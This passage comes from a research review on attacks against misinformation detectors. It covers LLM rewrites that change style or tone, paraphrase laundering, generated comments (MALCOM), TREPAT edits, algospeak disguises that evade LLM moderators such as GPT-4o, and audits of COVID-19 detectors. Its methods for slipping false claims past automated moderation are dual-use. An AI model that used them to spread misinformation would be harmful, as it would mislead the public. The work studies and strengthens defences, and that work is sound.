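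D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the detector's probabilities for two versions differ and is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Two more penalties are for wrong verdicts on the original article and wrong guesses about why a fake article is fake (for example, because it lacks credible sources).

The restyled articles account for nearly all of the improvement. Without them, SheepDog scores 0.53 on the rewritten LUN articles, about the same as plain RoBERTa, but without the reasons it still scores 0.85. Training on text from GPT-3.5, the same model that wrote the attack, can explain only a small part of the gain, because a version of SheepDog that used Llama 2 instead still scored 0.82 on LUN.

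Wu and colleagues tested whether rewriting preserved the facts by having GPT-3.5 extract the central claim of one version and judge whether the other version supported it. GPT-3.5 judged the claim supported in 86% to 89% of cases. The test covered the sober versions used for training but not the CNN and National Enquirer articles used in the attack, and GPT-3.5 had also done the rewriting.

Such a check can miss changes that affect whether an article still deserves its label, as one of their own examples shows. The headline of a fake article says that the police "busted" Barack Obama's daughter, but the text says that the Secret Service took her away before the police arrived. The sober version is headed "Malia Obama's Recent Activities Raise Concerns". It no longer contains the claim that the original article itself contradicts, so it is less clear that it should be labelled "fake".

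### Changing only the tone

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, isolated tone from other elements of a publisher's style, such as vocabulary and structure. They told a language model to rewrite articles to sound positive, negative or neutral without changing any facts or the length. They used the same three collections as Wu and colleagues, keeping LUN to test on unfamiliar material.

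Earlier research had linked negative sentiment with fake news and positive sentiment with real news. The first attack therefore made real articles negative and fake ones positive.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.81 → 0.60 | 0.74 → 0.58 |
| SheepDog | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training for the task | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no training for the task | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.47 → 0.41 |

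The team then gave Llama 3.1 every article in each of the three tones and recorded which verdicts changed. Neutral text was the most damaging. Llama had correctly flagged 22 of the 45 fake articles in the PolitiFact test set and 267 of the 792 in the GossipCop test set. It had also correctly accepted 633 real GossipCop articles.

| Tone | PolitiFact: F-score | PolitiFact: flagged fakes now accepted | GossipCop: F-score | GossipCop: flagged fakes now accepted | GossipCop: accepted real articles now flagged |
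|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | – | 0.54 | – | – |
| Positive | 0.64 | 4 of 22 | 0.52 | 10% | 41% |
| Negative | 0.69 | 2 of 22 | 0.54 | 13% | 47% |
| Neutral | 0.59 | 10 of 22 | 0.49 | 48% | 13% |

The columns for flagged fakes are equivalent to a targeted attack's success rate. Rewriting each flagged article once in a neutral tone, without consulting the detector, got nearly half of them past Llama. Emotional rewrites mostly had the opposite effect and made real celebrity news look fake. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that detectors associate a neutral tone with news agencies and an emotional one, whether positive or negative, with fake news.

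Not every detector has this bias. Qwen2.5 had an extreme form of it and classified 96% of the neutral fake articles from GossipCop as real. SheepDog had the opposite bias on the same texts, flagging 96% of the fake articles but also 93% of the real ones. DeBERTa, trained on the original articles, also leaned towards "fake", but much less. An attacker's success with neutral wording would therefore depend on the detector.

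A misinformation expert compared 30 PolitiFact rewrites, ten for each tone, with their originals to check whether the facts had changed. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts intact, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the language model had altered quotations. The neutral result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if one in seven neutral rewrites changed a fact, a sample of ten would contain no errors about one time in five.

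The team's own detector, AdSent, uses the attack's rewriting method as a defence. A language model first rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, and Llama 3.1 8B then learns to classify the neutral versions. In use, every incoming article is rewritten the same way before it is classified, so its original tone can no longer serve as a cue. AdSent scored 0.88 on the neutral PolitiFact articles and 0.78 on the neutral GossipCop articles, compared with 0.83 and 0.40 for SheepDog.

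That comparison favours AdSent, because it always works with neutral text. The publisher-style attack is a fairer test. AdSent had not trained on it and SheepDog was designed to resist it, but AdSent still scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on the four PolitiFact versions, against 0.80 to 0.82 for SheepDog. The team also trained both detectors on PolitiFact and tested them on LUN. SheepDog scored only 0.66 on the original articles and 0.60 on the neutral ones. AdSent scored higher on both, and its score fell less with the change of tone. However, AdSent needs an extra rewriting step for every article, and if the rewriting changes a fact, the detector receives the wrong version.

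A rewrite can change a text's tone even if nobody asks for it. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) tested 17 detectors on COVID-19 posts and LIAR statements before and after three language models paraphrased them. On the COVID-19 posts, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.2% with GPT's paraphrases, 90.2% with Llama's and 87.7% with those of Pegasus, an older model. Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on LIAR, but the detectors were right only about a quarter of the time on the original statements.

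The losses are much smaller than in the style attacks, perhaps because an ordinary paraphrase keeps most of a post's style. Das and Dodge checked meaning only with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. Pegasus's paraphrases had by far the lowest scores, so some of its success may come from changing the posts' meaning. BERTScore also missed changes of tone. About 7% of GPT's paraphrases shifted substantially in sentiment, many despite high similarity scores. In one case, BERT flagged a post containing words such as "hoax" but not Llama's paraphrase, which contained the phrase "essential tip".

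### When machine-written text looks fake

Rewriting by a language model can also make detectors more likely to label a real article as fake. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained five kinds of detector, each in two sizes, on real articles by people, fake articles by people and fake articles by ChatGPT. In the GossipCop tests, the detectors caught at least 98% of ChatGPT's fake articles but only 56% to 78% of the human ones. They labelled 80% to 93% of real articles by people as real, but only 24% to 58% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news.

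The training data explain much of this. Every machine-written article in the data was fake, so machine authorship predicted the label perfectly. This is the extreme case, r = 1, of the formula from *Competency Problems*. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased real news to the training data, the detectors classified 89% to 95% of the paraphrases as real. They also caught 6 to 13 percentage points more of the fake articles written by people.

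A detector that treats machine-written style as a sign of fake news would wrongly flag a true report that a journalist polished with ChatGPT, and would probably catch a false one that a propagandist polished the same way. The BERT and RoBERTa detectors that Wu and colleagues attacked couldn't have learned this cue, because they were trained only on the original articles. Whether machine rewriting hides or exposes a false story may therefore depend on the detector's training data. However, this cue can't explain why SheepDog flagged nearly all the neutral GossipCop articles, since its training data included machine-written versions of both real and fake news.

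Su and colleagues compared 100 pairs of original and paraphrased articles from each of their two collections. The pairs scored 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity, and two of the researchers rated readability, authenticity and style. None of these ratings directly tests whether names, numbers and events stayed the same.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to tell truthful personal stories from invented ones. People and Llama 3.3 then rewrote stories that the detector had classified correctly and confidently, with up to ten attempts each and the detector's score shown after every attempt. Llama's rewrites led the detector to classify 90.6% of the invented stories as truthful, but only 4.2% of the truthful stories as invented.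 People succeeded in about half the cases in both directions.

Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people used specific cues to deception, while Llama made generic changes that happened to signal truth. When rewriting the lies, Llama reached its largest change in score after an average of 2.4 attempts. To check the content, 349 other people rated whether each version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the story. Llama's versions did about as well as the originals, but the team had to discard 70 of the human rewrites. Such a short summary leaves out most details, though, and a story about getting a new dog is very different from news.

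### Small pieces of a rephrasing

Full rewrites change far more of a text than is necessary to reverse the detector's verdict. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, which uses a language model only to suggest changes. TREPAT splits the text into sentences or long phrases and has the model rephrase each one, more formally for tweets and less formally for other texts. It then compares each rephrasing with the original and separates the differences. In one example, a rephrased sentence about food prices yields three independent changes: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease".

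TREPAT applies these changes one at a time with the same kind of search as BeamAttack, keeping the five best variants at each step. If it runs out of changes, the language model rephrases the best variant so far.

The test's main novelty is that it limits each attack to 50 queries per text. Social media platforms don't publish their posting limits, but Przybyła and colleagues cite estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day. The table shows the share of BERT's verdicts that each attack changed under this limit, with BODEGA scores in brackets. The last column gives results for a simpler version of TREPAT that tries whole rephrasings of each fragment without separating the changes.

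| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | BERT-ATTACK, random word order | TREPAT | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 35% (0.23) | 35% (0.23) | 39% (0.23) | 56% (0.16) |
| Fact checking | 41 words | 31% (0.23) | 17% (0.12) | 44% (0.33) | 64% (0.38) |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5% (0.03) | 6% (0.03) | 14% (0.12) | 17% (0.10) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0% (0.00) | 11% (0.07) | 19% (0.17) | 30% (0.26) |

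TREPAT's advantage over BERT-ATTACK, measured by BODEGA score, is largest on news articles. On a 709-word article, BERT-ATTACK uses all 50 of its queries to rank the words before it replaces any. A version of BERT-ATTACK that picks words at random skips the ranking and changes 11% of verdicts. The rest of TREPAT's advantage must come from better changes. The language model proposes them without querying the detector, and each can replace several words, so every query tests a plausible edit.

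The query limit protects the detector more than TREPAT weakens it. With unlimited queries, BERT-ATTACK changed 96% of BERT's verdicts on news articles, but under the limit even the best version of TREPAT left 70% unchanged. TREPAT still uses numerical scores, which platforms don't reveal. With 250 queries per text, BeamAttack's wider search begins to improve results.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts, one by TREPAT and one by a word-replacement program, without knowing which program had written which. Where they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version closer to the original meaning in 64% of propaganda sentences and 75% of news articles, with the other tasks in between. In fact checking, however, they found its language less natural in 60% of cases. The comparison did not measure how often TREPAT preserves the facts. The language model also tended to replace crude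 or sensitive expressions with euphemisms, which can weaken the wording that a propagandist wants to keep.

### Comments instead of edits

If a detector also uses the replies to a story, an attacker can add a comment instead of changing the story. This leaves the facts intact, and the attacker needn't be the story's author. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) trained a small language model to write such comments. The training rewards comments that resemble real ones, stay close to the article's headline and move a detector towards a chosen verdict.

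Generated comments meant to make detectors label GossipCop articles and PHEME rumours as "real" succeeded 98% and 97% of the time, respectively, against the detector used to train the comment generator. Against five detectors not used in training, they succeeded 88% to 96% of the time on GossipCop and 76% to 89% on PHEME. The comments therefore transferred well between detectors, unlike many word-level edits.

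These figures describe the best case for the attacker, a newly published article with no other comments. The detectors were also weak, with accuracies between 61% and 78%. Copying a real comment from another article with the desired label succeeded 64% to 82% of the time on the unseen detectors. Much of the problem is therefore that one comment can outweigh the article. On GossipCop articles that already had up to 20 comments, the success rate stayed above 80% if the attacker added about two comments for every five existing ones.

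Le and colleagues tested filters that removed comments with several suspicious spellings or little connection to the article. The filters stopped most attacks that rely on misspelling, but not MALCOM's comments, and the spelling filter also removed about a third of the real comments. People recognised a MALCOM comment as machine-written 61% of the time, but with only 46 answers, this was not clearly better than guessing.

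Newer language models can write comments for more specific purposes. *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection* (2024) has them take a fixed stance, pose as the publisher, imitate an echo chamber or dilute comments that debunk the story. An attacker may not need a language model, since Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, describe attacks that select and insert real users' comments, similar to the copying in the MALCOM tests. *CogniDir* (2025), which proposes a defence, still describes the weakness of detectors that read comments as understudied.

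### Do language models resist rewriting better?

In 2023 tests, publisher-style rewriting lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more than those of BERT on PolitiFact and GossipCop, and Llama 2 scored below 0.35 on all three collections tested. Training Llama 2 on the original articles raised its score on the rewritten PolitiFact articles only from 0.33 to 0.37. Adding restyled articles to the training data raised it to 0.44, compared with 0.76 for RoBERTa, a far smaller model.

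In the 2026 test with positive fake news and negative real news, the scores of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 fell by only 0.04 to 0.05, while RoBERTa's fell by 0.16 to 0.22. The smaller drops do not necessarily show greater robustness, because a detector that starts near the level of guessing has little room to fall. After the attack, Llama scored higher than RoBERTa on PolitiFact (0.68 against 0.60) but lower on GossipCop (0.50 against 0.58). On neutral GossipCop articles, Llama scored 0.49 and Qwen2.5 only 0.37, compared with 0.70 for DeBERTa, which was trained on the task.

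Singh and Goyal (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B without training them for the task. Under the strongest style attack, the models did worse than random guessing but stayed just as confident, so low confidence is not a reliable warning sign here, as was also the case with homoglyphs.

Singh and Goyal attribute nearly all of the damage to sensational and emotional rewrites and find neutral ones largely harmless, which seems to contradict the AdSent study. This may be because Singh and Goyal examined whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, while Tahmasebi and colleagues counted changed verdicts. Emotional rewriting also did great damage in the AdSent study, but mainly by making detectors label real news as fake. For someone trying to get a false story accepted, the neutral rewrite is what matters,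 and the AdSent counts are more direct evidence of its effect.

Training a language model for the task removes much of its disadvantage on ordinary text, but does not clearly make it less vulnerable to rewriting. In Das and Dodge's COVID-19 test, a trained Llama's score fell from 93.9% to 87.9% on the Pegasus paraphrases, almost the same as BERT's fall from 93.0% to 87.7%. TREPAT's results also show no consistent advantage for the larger Gemma detectors over BERT.

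AdSent, a trained Llama 3.1, is the strongest evidence so far for using language models as detectors. But it differs from SheepDog in three ways: it uses a much larger model, trains on neutral text, and rewrites every article before judging it. The study doesn't include a Llama 3.1 trained on the original articles, which would show how much the model itself contributes. The detectors in these 2026 tests have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the far more capable models that a large platform could use.

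## Whether altered texts still carry their message

An altered text that gets past a detector is useless to a propagandist if it no longer conveys the false claim to readers. BODEGA's automatic scores can't establish whether it does, because they rely on BLEURT-20, which only lightly penalises a negation or a changed number. Several teams have therefore asked people to judge altered texts. The share of texts judged to have kept their meaning ranges from 7% to 99%, depending on the type of edit, how the team picked the texts and what it asked the raters.

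### The best examples in BODEGA

Przybyła and colleagues inspected texts that BERT-ATTACK had altered to change the BiLSTM's classification. They took the 20 with the highest BODEGA scores in each task, 80 in total, and sorted them by the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Typo or punctuation | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
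| Grammar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Change in a few minor sentences only | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The team counted only the texts in the last row as failures, so 66 of the 80 texts, or 82.5%, kept their meaning. Rumour threads did worst because the replies seldom repeat what the first post says, so changing one word in that post can alter the meaning of the whole thread.

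The 82.5% is inflated because it comes from the best examples. Every successful attack has a confusion score of 1, so only the two similarity scores affect how successes rank, and the top 20 are the texts that seem to have changed least. BERT-ATTACK changed the BiLSTM's prediction on roughly 330 to 390 texts per task, so the inspected texts are the top 5% or 6%. The rest probably lost their meaning more often.

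The figure also depends on a lenient rule for long texts. In an article about the Syrian war, BERT-ATTACK changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in the sentence announcing that the government had retaken it. The team put this text in the fifth row because the rest of the article still carries the original message. If all 15 texts in that row counted as failures, the share that kept their meaning would fall to 64%. The rule suits hyperpartisan news, where the label describes the outlet's slant, but it would be wrong for an article whose harm comes from a single false sentence.

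### Why the leading teams came last

Przybyła and colleagues, who organised InCrediblAE, avoided this selection problem by drawing 100 successful examples at random from each of the six teams. All were attacks on the adversarially trained RoBERTa in the fact-checking task. One organiser and one contestant compared each altered text with its original, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether the edit preserved the meaning, changed it or produced nonsense. A changed name, year or place counted as a change of meaning. A third rater settled disagreements.

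The first two raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for instance, a kappa of 0.52 means that the raters agreed on about 71% of the texts. Individual ratings are therefore unreliable, but this much disagreement can't explain differences as large as those in the table. The last column is the share of verdicts changed multiplied by the share of successful attacks that kept the text's meaning.

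| Team | Main type of edit | Kept meaning, according to people | Semantic score | BODEGA score | Verdicts changed | Verdict changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | homoglyphs | 99% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 50% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | homoglyphs or words | 96% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | homoglyphs and spaces | 62% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 100% | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 14% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 100% | 14% |
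| OpenFact | words | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 100% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words | 7% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 100% | 7% |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners led the automatic ranking, but human raters ranked them last. Across the six teams, the rank correlation between the BODEGA score and the human ratings is −0.94, where −1 would be an exact reversal. The score was clearly a poor guide to whether these altered texts kept their meaning, though six teams are too few to establish a general rule.

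The two rankings are reversed partly because the BODEGA score counts every failed attack as 0, while the raters saw only successful ones. SINAI changed just half of the verdicts, so it couldn't have scored well on BODEGA however faithful its edits were.

The semantic score can also stay high when a claim is reversed, because it is an average over the claim and the evidence. If an attack negates only the claim, the claim might score 0.67 on BLEURT-20, as in the example from Anschütz and colleagues, and the evidence 1, for an average of about 0.84. OpenFact and TextTrojaners averaged 0.82 and 0.84, so their scores are compatible with reversed claims.

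TextTrojaners' program, BeamAttack, made this worse by using BLEURT to choose among its successful versions of each text. It therefore tended to submit the versions whose errors BLEURT was least able to detect, and BODEGA then graded them with BLEURT too.

The raters found that 63% of TextTrojaners' examples changed the meaning and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to replacements that suit the context but not the original word, such as antonyms. They suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. Of 2,130 single-word replacements they analysed across all tasks, 44% left every word's part of speech unchanged, but some of these grammatical replacements were still absurd.

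Lewoniewski and colleagues, the OpenFact team, examined a subset of their own adversarial examples. About half of the edits introduced false information, such as changing "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". Another quarter were negations. One changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack", which turns a false claim into a true one. A detector that accepts the edited claim is then correct, and the text no longer spreads the original falsehood.

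They also defend their results by noting that their altered texts contain six sentences on average, so most of a text's meaning may survive even if one sentence is reversed. This argument is reasonable for news articles but not for fact checking, where the label depends on a single claim.

SINAI's homoglyphs left the words themselves unchanged, but the spaces that TurQUaz put inside words sometimes changed their meaning or made the text unreadable.

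These figures apply only to fact checking. Nobody rated the COVID-19 tweets, the propaganda sentences, the news articles or the rumour threads in the competition.

### Readers who see only the altered text

InCrediblAE's raters saw the original beside the altered version, whereas people on a platform see only the altered post. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label texts as positive or negative without seeing the originals, though the texts were film and service reviews rather than misinformation. Participants labelled 88.8% of the unaltered reviews correctly, but only 71.9% of those altered by nine word-replacement programs.

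People correctly labelled 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, 71.1% of those altered by BERT-ATTACK and only 55.4% of those altered by CLARE, which is close to guessing. OpenFact used CLARE for its fact-checking texts, so its poor result in InCrediblAE is consistent with this. A review usually expresses its opinion in several places, while a factual claim can depend on one word, so the same program would probably distort claims more.

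The participants marked 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. They knew that a program had changed some of the texts, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed. Still, some edits would make almost anyone suspicious, such as the mention of a "Donald Hobo" in an altered fake-news story that Dyrmishi and colleagues cite from the 2021 experiments by Ali, Khan and colleagues.

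Rewrites by language models seem to preserve meaning better, but the checks have been lenient. Wan and colleagues showed three experts 100 pairs of an original text and its rewrite, mixed with 100 pairs of randomly chosen texts, and asked whether both texts in each pair described the same fact. The experts gave the expected answer for 87%, 92.5% and 94% of the 200 pairs. Random pairs are easy to reject, so most of the errors probably concerned the rewrites. If all of them did, the experts thought that 26%, 15% and 12% of the rewrites no longer described the same fact.

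*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that 244 people, given a summary of the events, found altered versions of invented personal stories as realistic as the originals. As in the similar test by Pfründer and colleagues, readers can't tell from a summary whether smaller details have changed.

The linguists who compared TREPAT's edits with word replacements agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness when both had a preference. With two options, random guesses would agree about half the time, so the results on naturalness are weak. Some differences in meaning were obvious, though. In one example from Przybyła and colleagues, BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", while TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data".

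### Algospeak about COVID-19

Social media users, as well as attack programs, disguise text. They adopt algospeak, wording chosen so that people understand a post but automated moderation does not. A heavier disguise may confuse readers as well as the detector. The Stanford study *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) measured both effects using COVID-19 misinformation.

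The researchers wrote 20 false sentences of 10 to 15 words, all of which GPT-4o classified as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each sentence that most influenced its verdict. A researcher then disguised up to five of those words, starting with the most influential, using seven strategies: code words, emoji, abbreviations, paraphrases, sound-alike spellings, misspellings that form another real word and misspellings that don't. Combining the 20 sentences, seven strategies and five levels of disguise produced 700 items. For example, the most heavily disguised emoji version of a sentence claiming that masks starve the brain of oxygen replaces "wear", "mask", "brain", "oxygen" and "die" with emoji.

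Seven language models then checked each item for misinformation. In a separate test, the same models stood in for readers and tried to restore the disguised words. A restoration counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

To summarise the first test, the team fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape that converts a detector's total into a score:

share of items missed = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(d − d₀)))

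Here d is the number of disguised words, k is the steepness of the curve and d₀ is the point at which the model misses half of the items. For GPT-4o-mini and code words, k is 1.48 and d₀ is 2.71. The curve predicts that the model will miss 7% of items with one code word, 26% with two, 61% with three and 87% with four. It actually missed 80% with four. An appendix gives d₀ as 3.70, but with the same k the curve would then predict only 61% at four code words, so 2.71 seems the better figure.

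As a reader, GPT-4o-mini did much worse. With a single code word in the sentence, it restored the word correctly only 40% of the time. Fillies and colleagues describe the writer's aim as making this product as large as possible:

share understood × share missed

With one code word, that is about 3% (0.40 × 0.07). Adding code words gets more items past the detector, but with enough of them for most items to pass, the model can no longer restore most of the words.

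The next table shows how many words had to be disguised before GPT-4o-mini missed half of the items as a detector, and how many before it failed on half of the restorations as a reader.

| Strategy | Half of items missed | Half of restorations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Misspellings that form a real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
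| Sound-alike spellings | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Misspellings that form no real word | more than 5 | more than 5 |

Most misspellings stayed readable but did little to help the text evade detection. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the items even when five words were misspelt into non-words.

The other models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B. They failed to flag half of the items at 1.7 to 2.7 code words, and failed to restore half of them at 0.5 to 1.2. So for every model, it took fewer code words to prevent restoration than to prevent detection. Heavier disguise significantly reduced detection in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and restoration in 33.

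Misspellings that form another real word are an important exception to the trade-off between evading detection and preserving the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast missed half of the items after 3.0 to 3.7 such changes, yet could still restore most of the words after five. A model can therefore fail to flag a disguised sentence even when it can work out what the sentence says.

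The study's greatest limitation is that it used language models in place of human readers, which could bias the results in either direction. People whose group uses a code word every day understand it at once, while newcomers may be more confused by it than a model trained on much of the internet. The restoration test also requires recovering the original word, but a reader can understand a paraphrase without knowing which word it replaced. The 0.8 for paraphrases is therefore weak evidence of whether people would understand the message.

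The data are also limited. Each point on a curve is based on 20 sentences, all in English, and a researcher invented the disguises rather than collecting wording that users had adopted. Ministral and Qwen have identical reading thresholds to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies, which is odd for two unrelated models and may be an error.

### How far to discount the success rates

Requiring altered texts to keep their meaning lowers success rates most for word replacement in fact checking. Under this requirement, OpenFact's success rate against the adversarially trained RoBERTa falls from 100% to about 11%, and TextTrojaners' falls to 7%. Nobody has rated a random sample of BERT-ATTACK's output in this task, but only 15 of its 20 best examples kept their meaning. Its 86% success rate against the BiLSTM is therefore unlikely to stay above about 65% if meaning must be kept, and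 probably falls much lower. The same calculation for rumour threads, where 12 of the best 20 examples kept their meaning, reduces a 79% success rate to at most about 47%.

The success rates of homoglyph attacks need almost no reduction for lost meaning, so SINAI's 97% against BERT in fact checking barely changes. The same is probably true of ordinary misspellings. For propaganda sentences and hyperpartisan articles, the BODEGA check found that only one of 40 examples lost its meaning, so a reduction as large as the one for fact checking would not be justified. But those were the best examples, and the right reduction for the rest is unknown.

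Preserving the meaning is only a minimum requirement. None of these checks measured whether people believed the altered texts or would share them, and InCrediblAE's organisers point out that readers may ignore a post whose letters look odd.

How many COVID-19 tweets keep their meaning after a successful attack is very uncertain. OpenFact changed 91% of BERT's verdicts on these tweets. If its edits damaged tweets as often as they damaged fact-checking texts, only about 10% of the tweets would have a changed verdict and the same meaning. The true share could be much higher, since a tweet often makes its point more than once. SINAI changed 47% of the verdicts on the same tweets, and this figure is more trustworthy because SINAI replaces letters with look-alikes, which keeps the wording the same.

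## Audits of COVID-19 detectors on ordinary text

Detectors also fail on posts that nobody has altered. Researchers can audit a trained detector for such failures by running it on ordinary texts from outside its dataset. An audit measures the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the texts a detector was trained on and those it classifies in use.

### Constraint 2021 and its sources

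Many COVID-19 detectors are trained on Constraint 2021, a dataset of 10,700 posts named after the workshop that used it for a competition. Wani and colleagues reached 98.41% accuracy on it. Its creators, Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (*Fighting an Infodemic*, 2020), took the 5,600 real posts from 14 official or verified Twitter accounts, such as those of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, keeping tweets that contained useful information, such as case numbers or vaccine progress. The 5,100 fake posts are claims from social media and fact-checking sites that the team had confirmed to be false.

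The real and fake posts therefore differ in length and vocabulary as well as truth. Real posts average 32 words and fake ones 22. "Cases", "tests" and "confirmed" are among the most common words in the real posts, and "trump", "says" and "video" are among those in the fake ones. A simple word-based classifier got an F-score of 0.93. Joy, Dofadar and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, got 0.98 with RoBERTa, which wrongly flagged 14 of the 1,120 real test posts and missed 36 of the 1,020 fake ones.

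Das, Basak and Dutta (2021), in *A Heuristic-driven Ensemble Framework for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, counted how often each account name and web domain appeared with each label. In the training data, all 258 posts linking to Medscape and all 110 posts naming the account of the World Health Organization's director-general were real. All 253 posts linking to The Spoof, a satirical site, were fake. Five of the six posts linking to The Guardian were also fake, so these counts don't necessarily reflect a source's reliability.

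The team then let an account name or domain override its language models if more than 88% of the training posts containing it had the same label. This raised the F-score from 0.983 to 0.988, about 11 fewer errors in 2,140 posts. However, the language models had already reached 0.983 without account names or links, which the team had removed from the text. If the models were recognising sources, they must have done so from the wording. Testing this requires true tweets by people who don't write like a health agency.

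### The same disease in different tweets

In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on Constraint 2021 and tested it on another set of COVID-19 tweets, which annotators had rated for false information. The table gives F-scores averaged over the two classes, weighted by class size.

| Training posts from Constraint 2021 | Constraint 2021 test | Other COVID-19 tweets |
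|---|---|---|
| All 6,420 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 64 selected posts | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 64 random posts | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| None | 0.34 | 0.46 |

On the unfamiliar tweets, the fully trained detector did worse than one with no training for the task. The trained detector caught 99% of the fake tweets but also flagged about 80% of the real ones. Since 172 of the 200 test tweets were real, labelling every tweet "real" would have been right 86% of the time.

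Word frequencies may explain the false alarms. "Virus" and "#coronavirus" are among the ten most common words in Constraint 2021's fake posts but not in its real ones, and both are also among the ten most common in the other set's real tweets. RoBERTa seems to have learned to accept official bulletins and flag everything else. The test set is small, with only 28 fake tweets, but sampling error can't explain a false-alarm rate of 80%.

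Training on 64 selected posts improved the detector's score because Bang and colleagues chose the posts with the help of 60 labelled tweets from the other set. With 64 random posts, the detector scored about the same as with none, so the improvement did not come mainly from learning to recognise misinformation.

Researchers still use Constraint 2021. In *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models*, Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026) combined it with a second COVID-19 collection and trained a BERT model that was 98% accurate on held-out posts from the two. They acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the model on real-world social media data, but they tested it on machine-written misinformation, where it caught 485 of 500 texts. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, since a detector that flagged every unfamiliar text would have caught all 500.

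Choosing other data doesn't necessarily remove the source cue. Sharifpoor, Okhovati and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and fact-checking health-related information about COVID-19 on Twitter/X*, merged seven collections and reached about 90% accuracy. One collection of tweets supplied about nine-tenths of the trustworthy texts but only 70 of the nearly 15,000 examples of misinformation. The team did not individually check most of the tweets in that collection. They verified 180 as trustworthy, then gave the same label to others with a similarity score above 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match.

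### From one collection to another

Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, trained fifteen language models on each of five collections. They tested each model only on held-out texts from the collection it was trained on, so despite the paper's title, none of the F-scores below measure generalization to other collections.

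| Collection | Labels | BERT | Range for all fifteen | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | true or false | 0.93 | 0.88–0.96 | BART |
| ReCOVery | reliable or unreliable | 0.78 | 0.75–0.91 | COVID-RoBERTa |
| COVID19FN | true or false | 0.65 | 0.40–0.83 | BART |
| COVID-CQ | for, against or neutral on a drug treatment | 0.76 | 0.61–0.78 | COVID-RoBERTa |
| CMU-MisCov19 | 17 categories | 0.54 | 0.30–0.58 | CT-BERT |

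Even on familiar sources, a good result on one collection doesn't predict a good result on another, and extra pretraining on COVID-19 text evidently doesn't fix this. CT-BERT, which had extra pretraining on tweets about COVID-19, was the best model on CMU-MisCov19 and the worst on COVID19FN. Extra pretraining on COVID-19 research papers raised RoBERTa's score on ReCOVery from 0.81 to 0.91 but lowered its score on CMU-MisCov19 from 0.53 to 0.40.

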